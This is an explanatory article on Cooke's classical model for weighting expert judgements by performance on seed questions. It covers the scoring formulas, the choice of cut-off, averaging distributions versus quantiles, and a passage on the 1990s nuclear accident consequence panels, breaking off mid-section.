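# Weighting experts by their performance on seed questions

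## Why ask experts questions whose answers are known

Expert elicitation means asking specialists to state, in probabilities, what they believe about a quantity that nobody has measured. Risk analysts use it to fill gaps in their models, such as the dose at which an industrial chemical kills people or the height floodwater will reach in a storm worse than any on record. They usually ask several specialists, who usually disagree. But analysts have to enter a single distribution for each parameter, so they have to decide how much weight to give each opinion.

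The classical model is one way of deciding how much weight to give each expert. Roger Cooke developed it in the 1980s at Delft University of Technology. The analyst asks the same experts two sets of questions. Target questions are the ones the study is meant to answer, and they have no measured answers available. Seed questions (also called calibration questions or seed variables) come from the same field, but the analyst knows the true answers, or soon will, and the experts do not. Experts who do well on the seed questions get more weight on the target questions.

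### Three builders and one house

Suppose a family has to rent a flat while their house is renovated, so they want to know how many weeks the work will take. They ask three builders, and each gives three quantiles. A quantile is a value that the expert thinks the true answer will fall below with a stated probability. The usual three are the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles.

| | 5% quantile | 50% quantile | 95% quantile |
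|---|---|---|---|
| Builder A | 6 weeks | 8 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Builder B | 8 weeks | 12 weeks | 20 weeks |
| Builder C | 12 weeks | 18 weeks | 30 weeks |

Builder A thinks there is a 5% chance that the work ends within 6 weeks, a 50% chance that it ends within 8, and a 5% chance that it takes more than 12. Builder C thinks the work is very unlikely to end within 12 weeks.

To combine the three, the family can take a weighted average of the distributions. If *f*ᵢ is the distribution of expert *i* and *w*ᵢ is that expert's weight, with all the weights adding up to 1, the pooled distribution is

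*f* = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*f*ₙ.

The literature confusingly calls the pooled curve the "decision maker". Under equal weighting, each expert gets a weight of 1/*n*, here one third. The builders put the chance of finishing within 12 weeks at 95%, 50% and 5%, so the pooled chance is 50%. If the family had reason to weight the builders 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the pooled chance would drop to 23%, and a three-month lease would probably be too short.

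The average here is of the builders' probabilities, not their estimates in weeks. Averaging the weeks at each quantile would give a 90% range of about 9 to 21 weeks. Averaging the distributions gives roughly 6 to 28, because the result keeps the builders' disagreement. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, found that averaging quantiles substantially worsens performance, even though the narrower range looks more useful. A geometric average of the distributions is also possible, but Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, point out that if one expert gives a value zero probability, the combined distribution does too, whatever the others think.

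Analysts often weight experts equally, which is easy and looks fair, but they seldom say why. French, Hanea and colleagues (2021) argue in *Introduction and Overview of Structured Expert Judgement* that fairness between experts is the wrong consideration when the experts are advising somebody else. For example, a family asking builders when it can move back into its home doesn't owe each builder an equal say. A better defence of equal weights is that any other weights are themselves uncertain, and bad ones could be worse than equal ones.

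Reputation, the obvious alternative to seed questions, seems to be a poor basis for weighting experts. According to Colson and Cooke, a review of six expert panels found that experts' ratings of one another tracked years of experience and publication records, but not actual performance. Weights based on scientific citations could produce pooled distributions with unacceptably low accuracy. A CV is mainly evidence that someone knows a subject, which appears to be a separate skill from knowing the limits of that knowledge.

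### What makes a usable seed question

The family could ask each builder how long the renovation of a similar house down the street took, if none of them had worked on it and its owner had kept the invoices. The builders should be able to give a reasonably narrow range that usually contains the truth, though nobody would expect the exact figure. A seed question must therefore come from the experts' field, and its answer must be unknown to them when they respond but known to the analyst by the end of the study.

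General-knowledge questions do not work as seed questions, even though they are the easiest to write. Experts do no better than anyone else when asked for the population of Venice, for example, and their results on such questions do not predict how they perform in their own field. Cooke, Max Mendel and W. Thijs had established this by 1988.

Cooke and Goossens (2008) argue in *TU Delft expert judgment data base* that any field with real experts must have measurements related to the question being studied, and that an analyst can make seed questions from them. Their argument rests on when expert judgement is appropriate. A panel is unnecessary for the speed of light, which physicists have measured, and inappropriate for the inclinations of a god, because there are no measurements for expertise to rest on. Expert judgement is appropriate for questions between these extremes, such as how toxic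 a substance is to humans. Scientists could measure this in principle but for obvious reasons do not, though they do have measurements for other species.

The argument shows that related measurements exist, but not that they are close enough to the target for skill at one to be evidence of skill at the other. Cooke and Goossens treat this as the key question about any set of seeds. Where no suitable seeds exist, they say, the analyst should give up the aim of a scientifically controlled result and settle for something more modest.

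A study of the North American Great Lakes shows the arrangement working. The opening of the St. Lawrence Seaway let in ocean-going ships, which brought invasive species with them. To estimate the harm, John Rothlisberger and colleagues asked experts what fishing, wildlife watching and water use would have been like in 2006 and 2025 had the species never arrived. No survey can answer that. But the researchers could also ask for actual 2006 figures, such as the pounds of fish landed or the days people spent fishing for sport, before US government agencies had released them, and later check the answers against the annual reports.

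Colson and Cooke describe a study in which nine experts answered 13 seed questions and 41 target questions. The experts' calibration scores ranged from 0.45 down to about one in a billion, though all nine had the positions and qualifications one would look for. The calibration score is the p-value of a test of whether true answers fall between an expert's quantiles as often as the stated probabilities imply, so higher is better. The lowest score probably exaggerates the differences between the experts, because 13 figures for one region in one year are unlikely to be independent, and a single mistaken belief could spoil several answers. Still, performance weighting, which bases the weights on the scores, gave all the weight to two of the nine experts. This barely changed the median estimates, but the 90% ranges were on average 34% wider under equal weighting.

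### Past and future, near and far

Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, sort seed questions along two lines. One is whether the answer is already on record (a retrodiction) or will appear only after the experts have responded (a prediction). The other is whether the question concerns the same subject as the targets (a domain question) or a neighbouring one (an adjacent question). The builders could face any of the four combinations:

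| | Prediction | Retrodiction |
|---|---|---|
| **Domain** | How long will the renovation across the road, due to end next month, have taken? *Most desirable* | How long did a similar house take last year? *Reasonably desirable* |
| **Adjacent** | How long will the new garage next door, now half built, have taken? *Reasonably desirable* | How long did a local office block take to build? *Last resort* |

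A prediction in this sense can be about the past. Hanea and Nane imagine a panel meeting in November 2019 to estimate the share of European children who will be unvaccinated in 2030. Questions about the share in 2015–2018 would count as predictions if the only source were a World Health Organization report due that December. Predictions are useful because experts can't look up the answers. With retrodictions, the analyst has to keep experts from doing so, and for remote studies Hanea and Nane advise having them answer these questions live, with the facilitator on the call.

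The line between domain and adjacent questions is harder to draw. Unpublished reports of *Salmonella* outbreaks in Dutch provinces supply domain questions if the targets are infections in those provinces, but only adjacent ones if the targets are infections across the whole country or the European Union. Sometimes only adjacent questions are available. When the parasite *Bonamia ostreae* turned up in an oyster species it had not infected before, there were no data on that pair, so analysts asked about the same parasite in a different oyster and about a related parasite in the same oyster.

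Even seed questions from the same domain as the target questions can differ from them substantially. In a Dutch study of dike failure, the seeds were ratios of predicted to measured water levels around 2 metres above the baseline. The targets were the same ratios above 3.5 metres. The quantity is identical and the experts are the right ones, but the seeds come from milder floods than the extreme ones that prompted the study.

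Seed questions can also fail because the experts lack the knowledge to answer them. An early panel on space debris had to estimate how many tracked particles had entered orbit in each year from 1961 to 1986, a choice of questions that Cooke and Goossens count as unsuccessful. The questions were about the right subject, but the experts did not know the yearly figures and had no reason to. They assumed steady growth, while the real numbers varied more or less at random.

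Hanea and Nane also want seed questions to have exactly the same format as the target questions. They cite two studies in which experts who were better at giving quantiles for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other. If skill doesn't carry over between tasks this similar, analysts should be cautious about assuming it carries over between subject areas.

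Researchers disagree about how many seed questions are enough. Cooke originally recommended eight to ten. Hanea and Nane would like at least 15 for a workshop of a day or more with up to 35 target questions, though they say this figure comes from practice and not from proper studies. Williams and colleagues cite an estimate by Bolger and Rowe that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration between experts would take 1,546 judgements, which is more than any panel will sit through. A realistic number of seeds can reveal that an expert is badly overconfident, but it cannot reliably rank two competent experts.

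### From reactor safety to Delft

In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published its Reactor Safety Study along with the experts' raw numbers, which showed how far apart the experts were and made the problem of combining their judgments hard to ignore. In an interview with Nane and Hanea (2021), in *Building on Foundations*, Cooke says a second generation of studies then recorded the experts' reasoning and gave each expert equal weight. A third generation, including his own studies, also measured the experts' performance.

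The Delft work received a grant from the Dutch environment ministry in 1987 for a project exploring what expert judgement could offer, according to *Fifteen years of expert judgement at TUDelft* (Goossens, Cooke and colleagues, 2008). In 1988, Cooke, Mendel and Thijs proposed scoring experts against known answers. The first applications came through Christian Preyssl at ESTEC, the European Space Agency's technical centre in the Netherlands. The panels were small, with four experts on propulsion, six on composite materials, and the seven who struggled with space debris.

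Cooke set out the theory in his 1991 book, *Experts in Uncertainty*. The name "classical model" refers to classical hypothesis testing, because the scoring treats each expert's set of probabilities as a statistical hypothesis and measures how well the data support it. Nuclear safety work for the European Commission then led to an official manual, the *Procedures Guide for Structured Expert Judgment* by Cooke and Goossens (1999). French and colleagues count more than 150 published studies that have used the method. The method has hardly changed since the book, and Cooke says this consistency helped build up a large database of applications.

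### Agreeing on the rule and not on the answer

Cooke took the phrase "rational consensus" from a 1981 book by Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner, in which the members of a group assign weights to one another's opinions until the process settles. Cooke thought this unscientific and very impractical for busy people, but he kept the phrase and gave it another meaning. In his version, the parties agree on a method for producing the pooled distribution before they know the result, and none of them has to adopt that result as a personal belief. Anyone who wants to back out afterwards has to show that the method broke some condition that a scientific procedure should meet.

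Cooke and Goossens list four such conditions:

- **Scrutability:** reviewers can inspect all the data and tools and reproduce the results.
- **Empirical control:** somebody checks the experts' numbers against observations.
- **Neutrality:** the scoring gives experts a reason to state what they really think.
- **Fairness:** nobody judges an expert before the results are in.

Empirical control is the condition that requires seed questions. Fairness, in this list, means that the experts start out equal. Their final weights can still differ, and an expert can end up with a weight of zero.

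Some studies have other aims and weight experts without considering who tends to be right. A study may set out to survey the opinions in a field, which Cooke and Goossens call a census. They quote guidance on earthquake hazards from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission under which an outlier on a panel of five might get a weight of 1/100 instead of 1/5, if that better represents the wider community. If the aim is political, the organiser seats equal numbers of experts from each interest group and weights them equally.

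Cooke and Goossens admit that schemes other than the classical model could also satisfy the four conditions. They see no scientific objection to equal weighting, as long as the equally weighted pool scores acceptably on the seeds. The case for performance weighting in particular therefore depends on its results and on people accepting the seeds. When critics doubt that the seeds represent the targets, Cooke's standard reply, as he told Nane and Hanea, is to describe two experts, one accurate and informative on the seeds and the other massively overconfident, and ask whether the critic would weight them equally on the targets. Anyone who says yes has rejected the seeds. The question is a good way to find out whether people find the seeds persuasive, but their answers are not evidence that the difference between the two experts would persist on the targets.

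### Delphi, SHELF and IDEA

In the best-known alternatives, the experts exchange views. In the Delphi method, they see one another's estimates and reasons over several rounds, without meeting, and revise their own, ideally until they converge. In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), they first give individual judgements, then discuss them with a facilitator and agree on the distribution that a rational, impartial observer of the discussion would hold. In the IDEA protocol, they estimate privately, discuss the results and estimate privately again. The analyst then averages the second set of estimates, using classical-model weights if there are seed questions from which to calculate them.

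Discussion can clear up misunderstandings about what a question means, which weighting cannot fix. But a confident speaker can also dominate the group, and a minority's worry about a hazard can be overlooked. Cooke complains that people who use Delphi or the Sheffield method could check their results against known answers but rarely do. Williams and colleagues did so while preparing a clinical trial of a diagnostic test for motor neurone disease. They put the same seed questions to a SHELF group and to the experts individually, and the SHELF distributions scored better than both equal weighting and the classical model. This was a single elicitation, but the researchers could make the comparison only because they knew the answers.

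## How the classical model scores and weights experts

The classical model gives each expert a calibration score and an information score on the seed questions. The information score depends on how concentrated the expert's distributions are. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off. The calculation can be done in a spreadsheet or with Excalibur, a free program that Delft developed for it.

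### Calibration

An expert's 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles divide the possible answers to a question into four bins. If the expert's probabilities are right, the true answer will fall in the lowest bin 5% of the time, in each of the two middle bins 45% of the time, and in the highest bin 5% of the time. The bins therefore have probabilities

*p* = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05).

When the answers to all *N* seed questions are in, the analyst counts how many fell in each bin and divides by *N* to get the frequencies *s* = (*s*₁, *s*₂, *s*₃, *s*₄). The following statistic measures how far these are from *p*:

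*T* = 2*N* × ( *s*₁ ln(*s*₁/*p*₁) + *s*₂ ln(*s*₂/*p*₂) + *s*₃ ln(*s*₃/*p*₃) + *s*₄ ln(*s*₄/*p*₄) ).

*T* is zero if the frequencies match the probabilities exactly, and it grows as the differences between them increase. An empty bin adds nothing to the sum.

Even a perfectly calibrated expert will usually have some mismatch, through luck. If the expert's probabilities are right and the seeds are independent of one another, *T* roughly follows a chi-square distribution with 3 degrees of freedom (there are four frequencies, but the last is fixed once the other three are known). The calibration score is the upper tail of that distribution, meaning the probability of a mismatch at least as large as the one observed:

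*C* = P(χ²₃ ≥ *T*).

Suppose three experts answer ten seed questions, with these results:

| | Below 5% quantile | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above 95% quantile | *T* | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Expert B | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 15.01 | 0.0018 |
| Expert C | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3.56 | 0.31 |

For Expert A, each outer bin contributes 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) = 0.0693, and each middle bin contributes 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45) = −0.0471. The four terms add up to 0.0444, and multiplying by 2*N* = 20 gives *T* = 0.888. A chi-square variable with 3 degrees of freedom exceeds 0.888 about 83% of the time. (In Excel, CHISQ.DIST.RT(0.888, 3) gives the same answer.)

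Expert B's 90% ranges should have missed about one of the ten true answers, but they missed six. If B's probabilities were right, a mismatch that large would happen less than twice in a thousand sets of ten questions.

The procedure looks like a hypothesis test, but Cooke and Goossens stress that nobody is accepting or rejecting experts with it.

The calibration score is fairly crude with only ten seeds. Expert A's 0.83 is the highest score possible, because ten answers cannot split into 0.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 0.5. A perfect score of 1 requires at least 20 seeds. Hanea and Nane also show by simulation that with ten seeds the true distribution of *T* is quite far from the chi-square curve.

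Hanea and Nane give an example of how odd the results can be. Two experts give identical ranges for ten questions, but one of them gives the exact true value as the median four times. An answer that equals the median is counted in the bin below it, so this expert gets counts of 1, 6, 2 and 1 and a score of 0.39, while the other scores 0.83. Hanea and Nane therefore advise treating any score above about 0.05 as good and not reading much into differences above that level.

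Ten seed questions also reveal overconfidence much better than underconfidence. Suppose an expert gives such wide ranges that all ten answers fall inside them, five above the expert's medians and five below. The calibration score is still 0.55, even though the ranges may be uselessly wide.

More seeds make the test stricter. If Expert C had the same frequencies on 20 seeds instead of 10, the calibration score would drop from 0.31 to 0.07. To compare experts who answered different numbers of questions, analysts keep the frequencies unchanged and use the smaller number of questions as *N*.

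The calibration score does not depend on how far a true answer falls outside the expert's range. If a builder's 95% quantile is 12 weeks, a job that takes 13 weeks and a job that takes 50 count as the same miss. This spares the analyst from having to compare an error in weeks with an error in euros, but it discards information that most people would want to use.

In *Convolution of Scale Invariant Continuous Ranked Probability Scores*, Nane and Cooke (2023) tested an alternative that uses the exact position of each true answer within the expert's distribution. It better rewards experts whose medians are close to the truth, and it doesn't need the chi-square approximation. But it doesn't penalise experts whose estimates are consistently too high or too low, a bias that the bin counts detect.

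### Information

Experts can avoid most misses by giving very wide ranges, so the model also uses an information score, which measures how concentrated each expert's distribution is compared with a uniform distribution over the plausible range of answers.

To find that range, which the literature calls the intrinsic range, the analyst takes the smallest interval that contains every expert's quantiles and the true answer, if it is known. If this interval runs from *L* to *U*, the analyst extends it by 10% of its length at each end:

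*L\** = *L* − 0.1(*U* − *L*) and *U\** = *U* + 0.1(*U* − *L*).

The 10%, called the overshoot, is a convention. A larger overshoot makes all the experts look informative and shrinks the relative differences between them. If the answer is a percentage, the analyst can use a range of 0 to 100.

Three quantiles do not determine a whole distribution, so the analyst spreads the probability evenly within each bin, which adds as little as possible to what the expert said. If *r*ₖ is the share of the intrinsic range that bin *k* covers, the information score for one question is

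*I* = *p*₁ ln(*p*₁/*r*₁) + *p*₂ ln(*p*₂/*r*₂) + *p*₃ ln(*p*₃/*r*₃) + *p*₄ ln(*p*₄/*r*₄).

The information score for a question is zero if the expert's distribution is uniform over the whole range, and it rises as the expert concentrates more probability in a smaller part of the range. An expert's overall information score is the average of these scores over the seed questions.

Suppose the three builders from the previous section gave their quantiles in answer to a seed question about a house that took 15 weeks. The lowest quantile was 6 weeks and the highest was 30, so the intrinsic range runs from 3.6 to 32.4 weeks. Builder A, who said 6, 8 and 12 weeks, put 90% of the probability into about a fifth of that range and gets an information score of 1.21. Builder B, who said 8, 12 and 20, scores 0.58. Builder C, who said 12, 18 and 30, scores 0.27.

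These scores depend on who else is on the panel. Without Builder C, the intrinsic range would end at 21.4 weeks and Builder A's score would drop to 0.74, even though A's answers would be the same. Analysts therefore can't compare information scores across studies. Experts who receive no weight also still influence the result, because their quantiles help set the range.

An expert who gives a wide range can score as high on information as one who gives a narrow range. On a question with a scale of 0 to 100, an expert who says 40, 50 and 60 scores about 1.15. So does one who says 15, 17 and 75, because that expert puts almost half of the probability between 15 and 17. Hanea and Nane, who give both examples, recommend measuring information on a logarithmic scale when the experts' answers to a question span more than about four orders of magnitude.

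### From scores to weights

If *C* is an expert's calibration score, *I* the average information score and α the cut-off, the expert's unnormalised weight is

*w* = *C* × *I* if *C* ≥ α, and *w* = 0 otherwise.

Dividing each *w* by the total makes the weights add up to 1. Suppose that Experts A, B and C have information scores of 0.5, 2.0 and 1.2:

| | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight with no cut-off | Weight with a cut-off of 0.05 |
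|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.828 | 0.5 | 0.414 | 52% | 52% |
| Expert B | 0.0018 | 2.0 | 0.0036 | 0.5% | 0 |
| Expert C | 0.314 | 1.2 | 0.376 | 47% | 48% |

Expert B is four times as informative as Expert A but gets less than a hundredth of the weight, because B's calibration score is about 1/460 of A's. To match A's weight, B would need an information score of about 230. The highest information score among the 322 experts whose scores Hanea and Nane collected from studies before 2006 was 3.81.

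B lost more weight than it gained by giving narrow ranges. Doubling their width would have lowered B's information score by only about 0.6, to 1.4. If this had been enough to make B's counts match A's, B would have received nearly 60% of the weight. The cut-off makes little difference in this example because B's weight was already close to zero without it.

Calibration dominates the product because calibration scores vary much more than information scores. In most panels, the best and worst calibration scores differ by at least four orders of magnitude, according to *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, a technical appendix on the method. Information scores usually differ by a small factor. The appendix gives a rule of thumb that halving the width of an expert's 90% range roughly doubles the information score. Misses can lower the calibration score a thousandfold.

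The designers didn't want experts to be able to make up for being wrong by being precise, and they intended information to matter mainly between experts who are about equally well calibrated.

But the product also turns small differences in calibration into large differences in weight. Expert C's counts differ from Expert A's by a single answer, which fell below C's 5% quantile instead of just above the median. If that answer had fallen just above the median, C's calibration score would have been 0.83 and C's weight would have risen from 47% to 70%. This is hard to reconcile with the advice to ignore differences between scores above 0.05. Calleo (2026) points out in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* that the weights depend on the numerical values of the scores and not just on their ranking.

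### Choosing the cut-off

The theory of the classical model requires a cut-off above zero but does not specify a value, not even the 0.05 familiar from statistics. Cooke (2008) recalls in *Response to discussants* that Simon French suggested choosing whichever cut-off gives the best pooled distribution, and this became the standard approach.

It works because the pooled distribution has quantiles of its own, so the analyst can score it on the seeds as if it were another expert. The only cut-offs worth trying are the experts' own calibration scores, because the set of experts who keep their weight changes only at those values. In the example there are three:

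- A cut-off of 0.0018 keeps all three experts.
- A cut-off of 0.31 keeps A and C.
- A cut-off of 0.83 keeps only A.

For each option, the analyst pools the remaining experts' distributions on all ten seeds, reads off the pool's 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles, and multiplies the pool's calibration score by its information score. The analyst then chooses the option with the highest product. The analyst can't predict which option that will be from the bin counts alone, because the pool's quantiles depend on where the experts' ranges lie and how much they overlap.

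This procedure often removes experts who did quite well. In a Dutch study of property investment, three portfolio managers and two risk analysts estimated office rents in large cities. Cooke and Goossens report the following scores on the 16 seeds:

| | Calibration | Information |
|---|---|---|
| Portfolio manager 1 | 0.33 | 0.86 |
| Portfolio manager 2 | 0.15 | 0.96 |
| Portfolio manager 3 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
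| Risk analyst 1 | 0.00006 | 1.54 |
| Risk analyst 2 | 0.004 | 0.61 |

With no cut-off, manager 1 would have received about 66% of the weight and manager 2 about 33%. With the optimal cut-off, manager 1 received all of it. A single expert received all the weight in 15 of the first 45 studies in the Delft database.

Hanea and Nane say that analysts and new facilitators are often nervous about giving experts zero weight, because it looks like throwing them out. They reply that the remaining experts have usually already contributed what a zero-weight expert knows. This is plausible when several experts give similar answers, but less reassuring when the excluded expert was the only one who disagreed, since the seed questions may not have covered the reason for the disagreement.

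Willy Aspinall, who has run many elicitations, prefers to set the cut-off low enough for every expert to keep some weight, rather than optimise it. Cooke says this is not really consistent with the theory but has worked well in practice.

An analyst could go further and search for the weights that give the best pool, without scoring individual experts. Cooke and Goossens tried this on real data and found that the weights generally did not reflect how well the experts had performed. In the property study, a pool of managers 1 and 3 would have outscored manager 1 alone. But that pool would have given weight to manager 3 and none to manager 2, who was better calibrated and more informative. The classical model does not allow this, because its cut-off removes experts in order of calibration, starting with the worst.

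Cooke and Goossens say that no theorem shows that performance weighting beats equal weighting or the best single expert, and that it is easy to invent examples where it doesn't.

### Global and item-specific weights

The weights so far are global, which means that each expert has the same weight on every question. However, most experts know more about some questions than others. Item-specific weights allow for this by replacing the average information score with the score for the question at hand:

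*w*ⱼ = *C* × *I*ⱼ if *C* ≥ α, and *w*ⱼ = 0 otherwise,

where *I*ⱼ is the expert's information score on question *j*. The calibration score stays the same throughout, because it only makes sense for a whole set of questions.

Suppose Expert A gives a wide range on one target question and scores 0.3 for information, while Expert C gives a narrow range and scores 2.0. With B excluded, A's weight on that question is 28% and C's is 72%. On another question, A scores 0.9 and C scores 0.4, so A's weight is 86% and C's is 14%. Experts can lower their own weight on a question by widening their ranges.

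Item-specific weights help only if experts know which questions they are unsure about. An expert who is most confident where he or she is most mistaken will gain weight on the wrong questions. Cooke and Goossens say there is anecdotal evidence that item-specific weights improve on global ones as experts receive more training in probability. The two use global weights unless the item-specific ones do markedly better on the seeds.

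### Whether honesty pays

Weighting experts could give them a reason to misstate their beliefs. For instance, if narrow ranges earned more weight, an expert who wanted influence would give ranges narrower than they believe is right. A scoring rule is strictly proper if experts can get their best expected score only by stating what they really believe.

Strictly proper rules for single questions have existed for decades, but Cooke did not use them for weighting because they can give a good score to a badly calibrated expert. Nane and Cooke give the example of an expert who gives each of 100 coin tosses a 50% chance of landing heads. Under the standard rules, this expert gets the same total score for 100 heads as for 50 heads and 50 tails, though 100 heads would be strong evidence that the probabilities were wrong.

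In his 2008 response, Cooke compares two imaginary weather forecasters. Each makes 1,000 forecasts, 100 at each of ten probabilities from 5% to 95%. For the first forecaster, it rains on 5 of the 100 days with a 5% forecast, on 15 of the days with a 15% forecast, and so on. For the second, it never rains when the forecast is below 50% and always rains when it is above. The second forecaster is wildly miscalibrated but gets a better score than the first, who is perfectly calibrated, under the quadratic rule, a standard strictly proper scoring rule (0.835 against 0.665).

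This example is less one-sided than Cooke suggests. Anyone who noticed the pattern could use the second forecaster's numbers to predict rain perfectly. But a risk analyst has to put the experts' probabilities into a model unchanged, so the first forecaster is more useful for that purpose.

The classical model scores a whole set of answers at once. Cooke and Goossens claim that the resulting weight is an asymptotically strictly proper scoring rule for average probabilities. To explain this, they imagine an expert who has given quantiles for many questions and then learns how the scoring works. If the expert could change the probabilities attached to those quantiles (5%, 50% and 95%) to maximize the expected weight, the expert would choose probabilities that matched their true beliefs.

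The cut-off is part of the argument because, as the number of seeds grows, the calibration score of an expert who states the wrong probabilities eventually falls below any fixed positive cut-off. That expert then gets zero weight, however high their information score is.

The claim is asymptotic, which matters a great deal because real studies often have about ten seeds. According to Calleo, critics have long objected that the calibration score is not a proper scoring rule. The following calculation shows how an expert with ten seeds could gain by exaggerating.

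Suppose that on each of ten seed questions, with a plausible range of 0 to 100, an expert has a bell-shaped belief with quantiles of 30, 50 and 70. Stating these honestly gives an information score of 0.55 and an expected calibration score of about 0.44. If the expert instead says 34, 50 and 66, the ranges are a fifth narrower, and the expert should expect 1.9 misses instead of 1. The expected calibration score drops to about 0.37, but the information score rises to 0.74, so the expected product goes up by about 13%. A cut-off of 0.05 hardly changes this. With 100 seed questions, narrowing the ranges this way would lower the expected product, because the expert would expect 19 misses instead of 10, and the loss in calibration would far outweigh the gain in information.

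In a typical study, the scoring discourages gross overconfidence but may slightly favour mild overconfidence. An expert would need to understand the scoring well to exploit this on purpose. The practical worry is probably that experts who are naturally a little overconfident will receive too much weight.

The claim also covers only average probabilities. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked whether the weights give experts a positive incentive to be honest about each variable. There is good reason to doubt that they do, because the calibration score depends only on the totals in each bin. An expert with 20 seeds could give slightly too wide a range on 18 of them, then deliberately set one of the other two ranges far too high and the other far too low. This would produce the right number of misses more reliably than honest answers would. The two deliberately wrong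 ranges could also be extremely narrow, which would raise the information score.

Cooke replied to Clemen that rewarding individual answers and obtaining an accurate and informative combination of them are quite different goals. He fairly defends the method's purpose, but concedes that the scoring does not ensure that experts answer each question honestly. In practice, analysts have to rely partly on the experts' professionalism and recorded reasoning.

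### Averaging distributions and averaging quantiles

As in the builders' case, the analyst averages the experts' distributions rather than their quantiles. Averaging quantiles would be simpler, because it needs no assumptions about how probability is spread between the quantiles. The two methods give similar results when the experts roughly agree, but can give very different ones when they don't.

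TU Delft OpenCourseWare's *More on averaging quantiles* uses a fictional pair of experts who estimate the chance that a dike will fail in severe conditions. One thinks failure is unlikely and the other thinks it is very likely. The course gives the pooled distributions, and the quantile averages follow directly from the experts' numbers:

| Chance of failure | 5% quantile | 50% quantile | 95% quantile |
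|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| Expert 2 | 75% | 85% | 90% |
| Average of distributions, equal weights | 2% | 46% | 90% |
| Average of quantiles, equal weights | 38.5% | 45% | 50% |
| Average of distributions, weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 2% | 6% | 86% |
| Average of quantiles, weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 9.3% | 13% | 18% |

With equal weights, the two averaging methods give almost the same median but different ranges. Averaging the quantiles gives a 90% chance that the answer is between 38.5% and 50%, which both experts think is extremely unlikely. Averaging the distributions gives that interval a chance of less than 1%, but the overall range is very wide. The width is accurate, since the experts flatly contradict each other and the analyst has no grounds for preferring either, though the course raises the question of what a decision maker could do with such an answer.

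With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the pooled median moves close to Expert 1's, but the upper end of the range still reflects Expert 2's view, which someone deciding whether to evacuate a town would probably want to know. The average of the quantiles stops at 18%, and a reader couldn't tell from it that one of the experts expects the dike to fail.

Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, explains the difference through the variance. Suppose two experts have distributions with means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂. The equally weighted average of their distributions has variance

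(σ₁² + σ₂²)/2 + (μ₁ − μ₂)²/4.

The second term grows as the experts move apart, so disagreement adds to the uncertainty. If both distributions are normal, the average of their quantiles has variance

((σ₁ + σ₂)/2)².

This formula does not include the experts' means, so the averaged range would stay as wide if two experts moved from near agreement to opposite ends of the scale. Cooke shows that, for distributions of any shape, the variance of the quantile average is never larger than the average of the experts' variances.

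Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, see the narrower distribution from averaging quantiles as a possible advantage. Averaging quantiles gives the same mean as averaging probabilities, and they argue that it can produce a better forecast even when the average of the distributions is already overconfident. They tested this on professional forecasts of economic growth and inflation. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which combined many teams' predictions of the epidemic in the United States, also adopted quantile averaging.

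The results from expert panels are much less favourable to averaging quantiles. Cooke compared it with averaging distributions, using equal weights for both, in 49 studies conducted since 2006. Averaging quantiles produced a calibration score below 0.05 in 28 of the studies, while averaging distributions did so in 2. In a study of oil emissions and prices, averaging distributions scored 0.88 and averaging quantiles scored about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

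The findings may differ because economic forecasters work from much the same data and tend to give overlapping ranges. Analysts usually convene expert panels because the data are missing, and these experts' ranges often do not overlap at all.

Averaging quantiles does suit a different task, filling in a value between two others. Cooke's example is a plume of pollution that widens as it drifts downwind. An expert might have given distributions for its width at 10 and 20 kilometres when an analyst needs one for 15. Averaging the two distributions could make the width at 15 kilometres more uncertain than at 20, which would make no sense. Averaging the quantiles avoids this, because the distance between the two estimates reflects the plume's growth and not a disagreement about it.

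## Nuclear accident consequences in the European and American panels of the 1990s

Nuclear regulators use computer codes to estimate the harm a reactor accident would do. Each code starts with a hypothetical release of radioactive material and models how it drifts downwind, settles on the ground, passes into crops and milk, and exposes people to radiation. It then estimates the deaths, illnesses and economic costs. Developers completed two such codes in 1990, MACCS for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and COSYMA for the European Commission.

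These codes need values for hundreds of inputs, many of which have never been measured under the right conditions. Goossens and Cooke report in *Expert judgement elicitation on probabilistic accident consequence codes* that the developers of both codes' predecessors had mostly chosen the uncertainty ranges themselves. But a developer who knows how a code uses an input, such as the speed at which iodine settles on grass, may not know much about the process itself. In 1991, the two commissions decided to ask specialists instead. They worked jointly because the physical processes are much the same on both continents and a joint study would have more experts to choose from.

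Eight panels answered 1,920 questions between 1993 and 1996. The panels covered atmospheric dispersion, deposition, radiation from material on the ground, transfer to animals, transfer through soil and plants, doses inside the body, and early and late health effects. Selection committees in Europe and the United States picked 68 experts for their reputation, publications, familiarity with uncertainty and range of viewpoints. Several of these criteria resemble credentials that did not correlate with performance in the review Colson and Cooke described.

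*Expert judgement for a probabilistic accident consequence uncertainty analysis* (Goossens, Harper and colleagues, 2000) describes the procedure. The experts first met to train in probability and go through the questions. They then had six to ten weeks to work out their 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles, using any models they liked, and to write down their reasoning. In most panels, the experts met again to compare approaches without revealing their numbers. Each expert then settled the final figures in a private session with two interviewers.

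### Asking about plumes instead of coefficients

COSYMA calculates how far a plume has spread sideways with the formula

σ = *a* *x*ᵇ,

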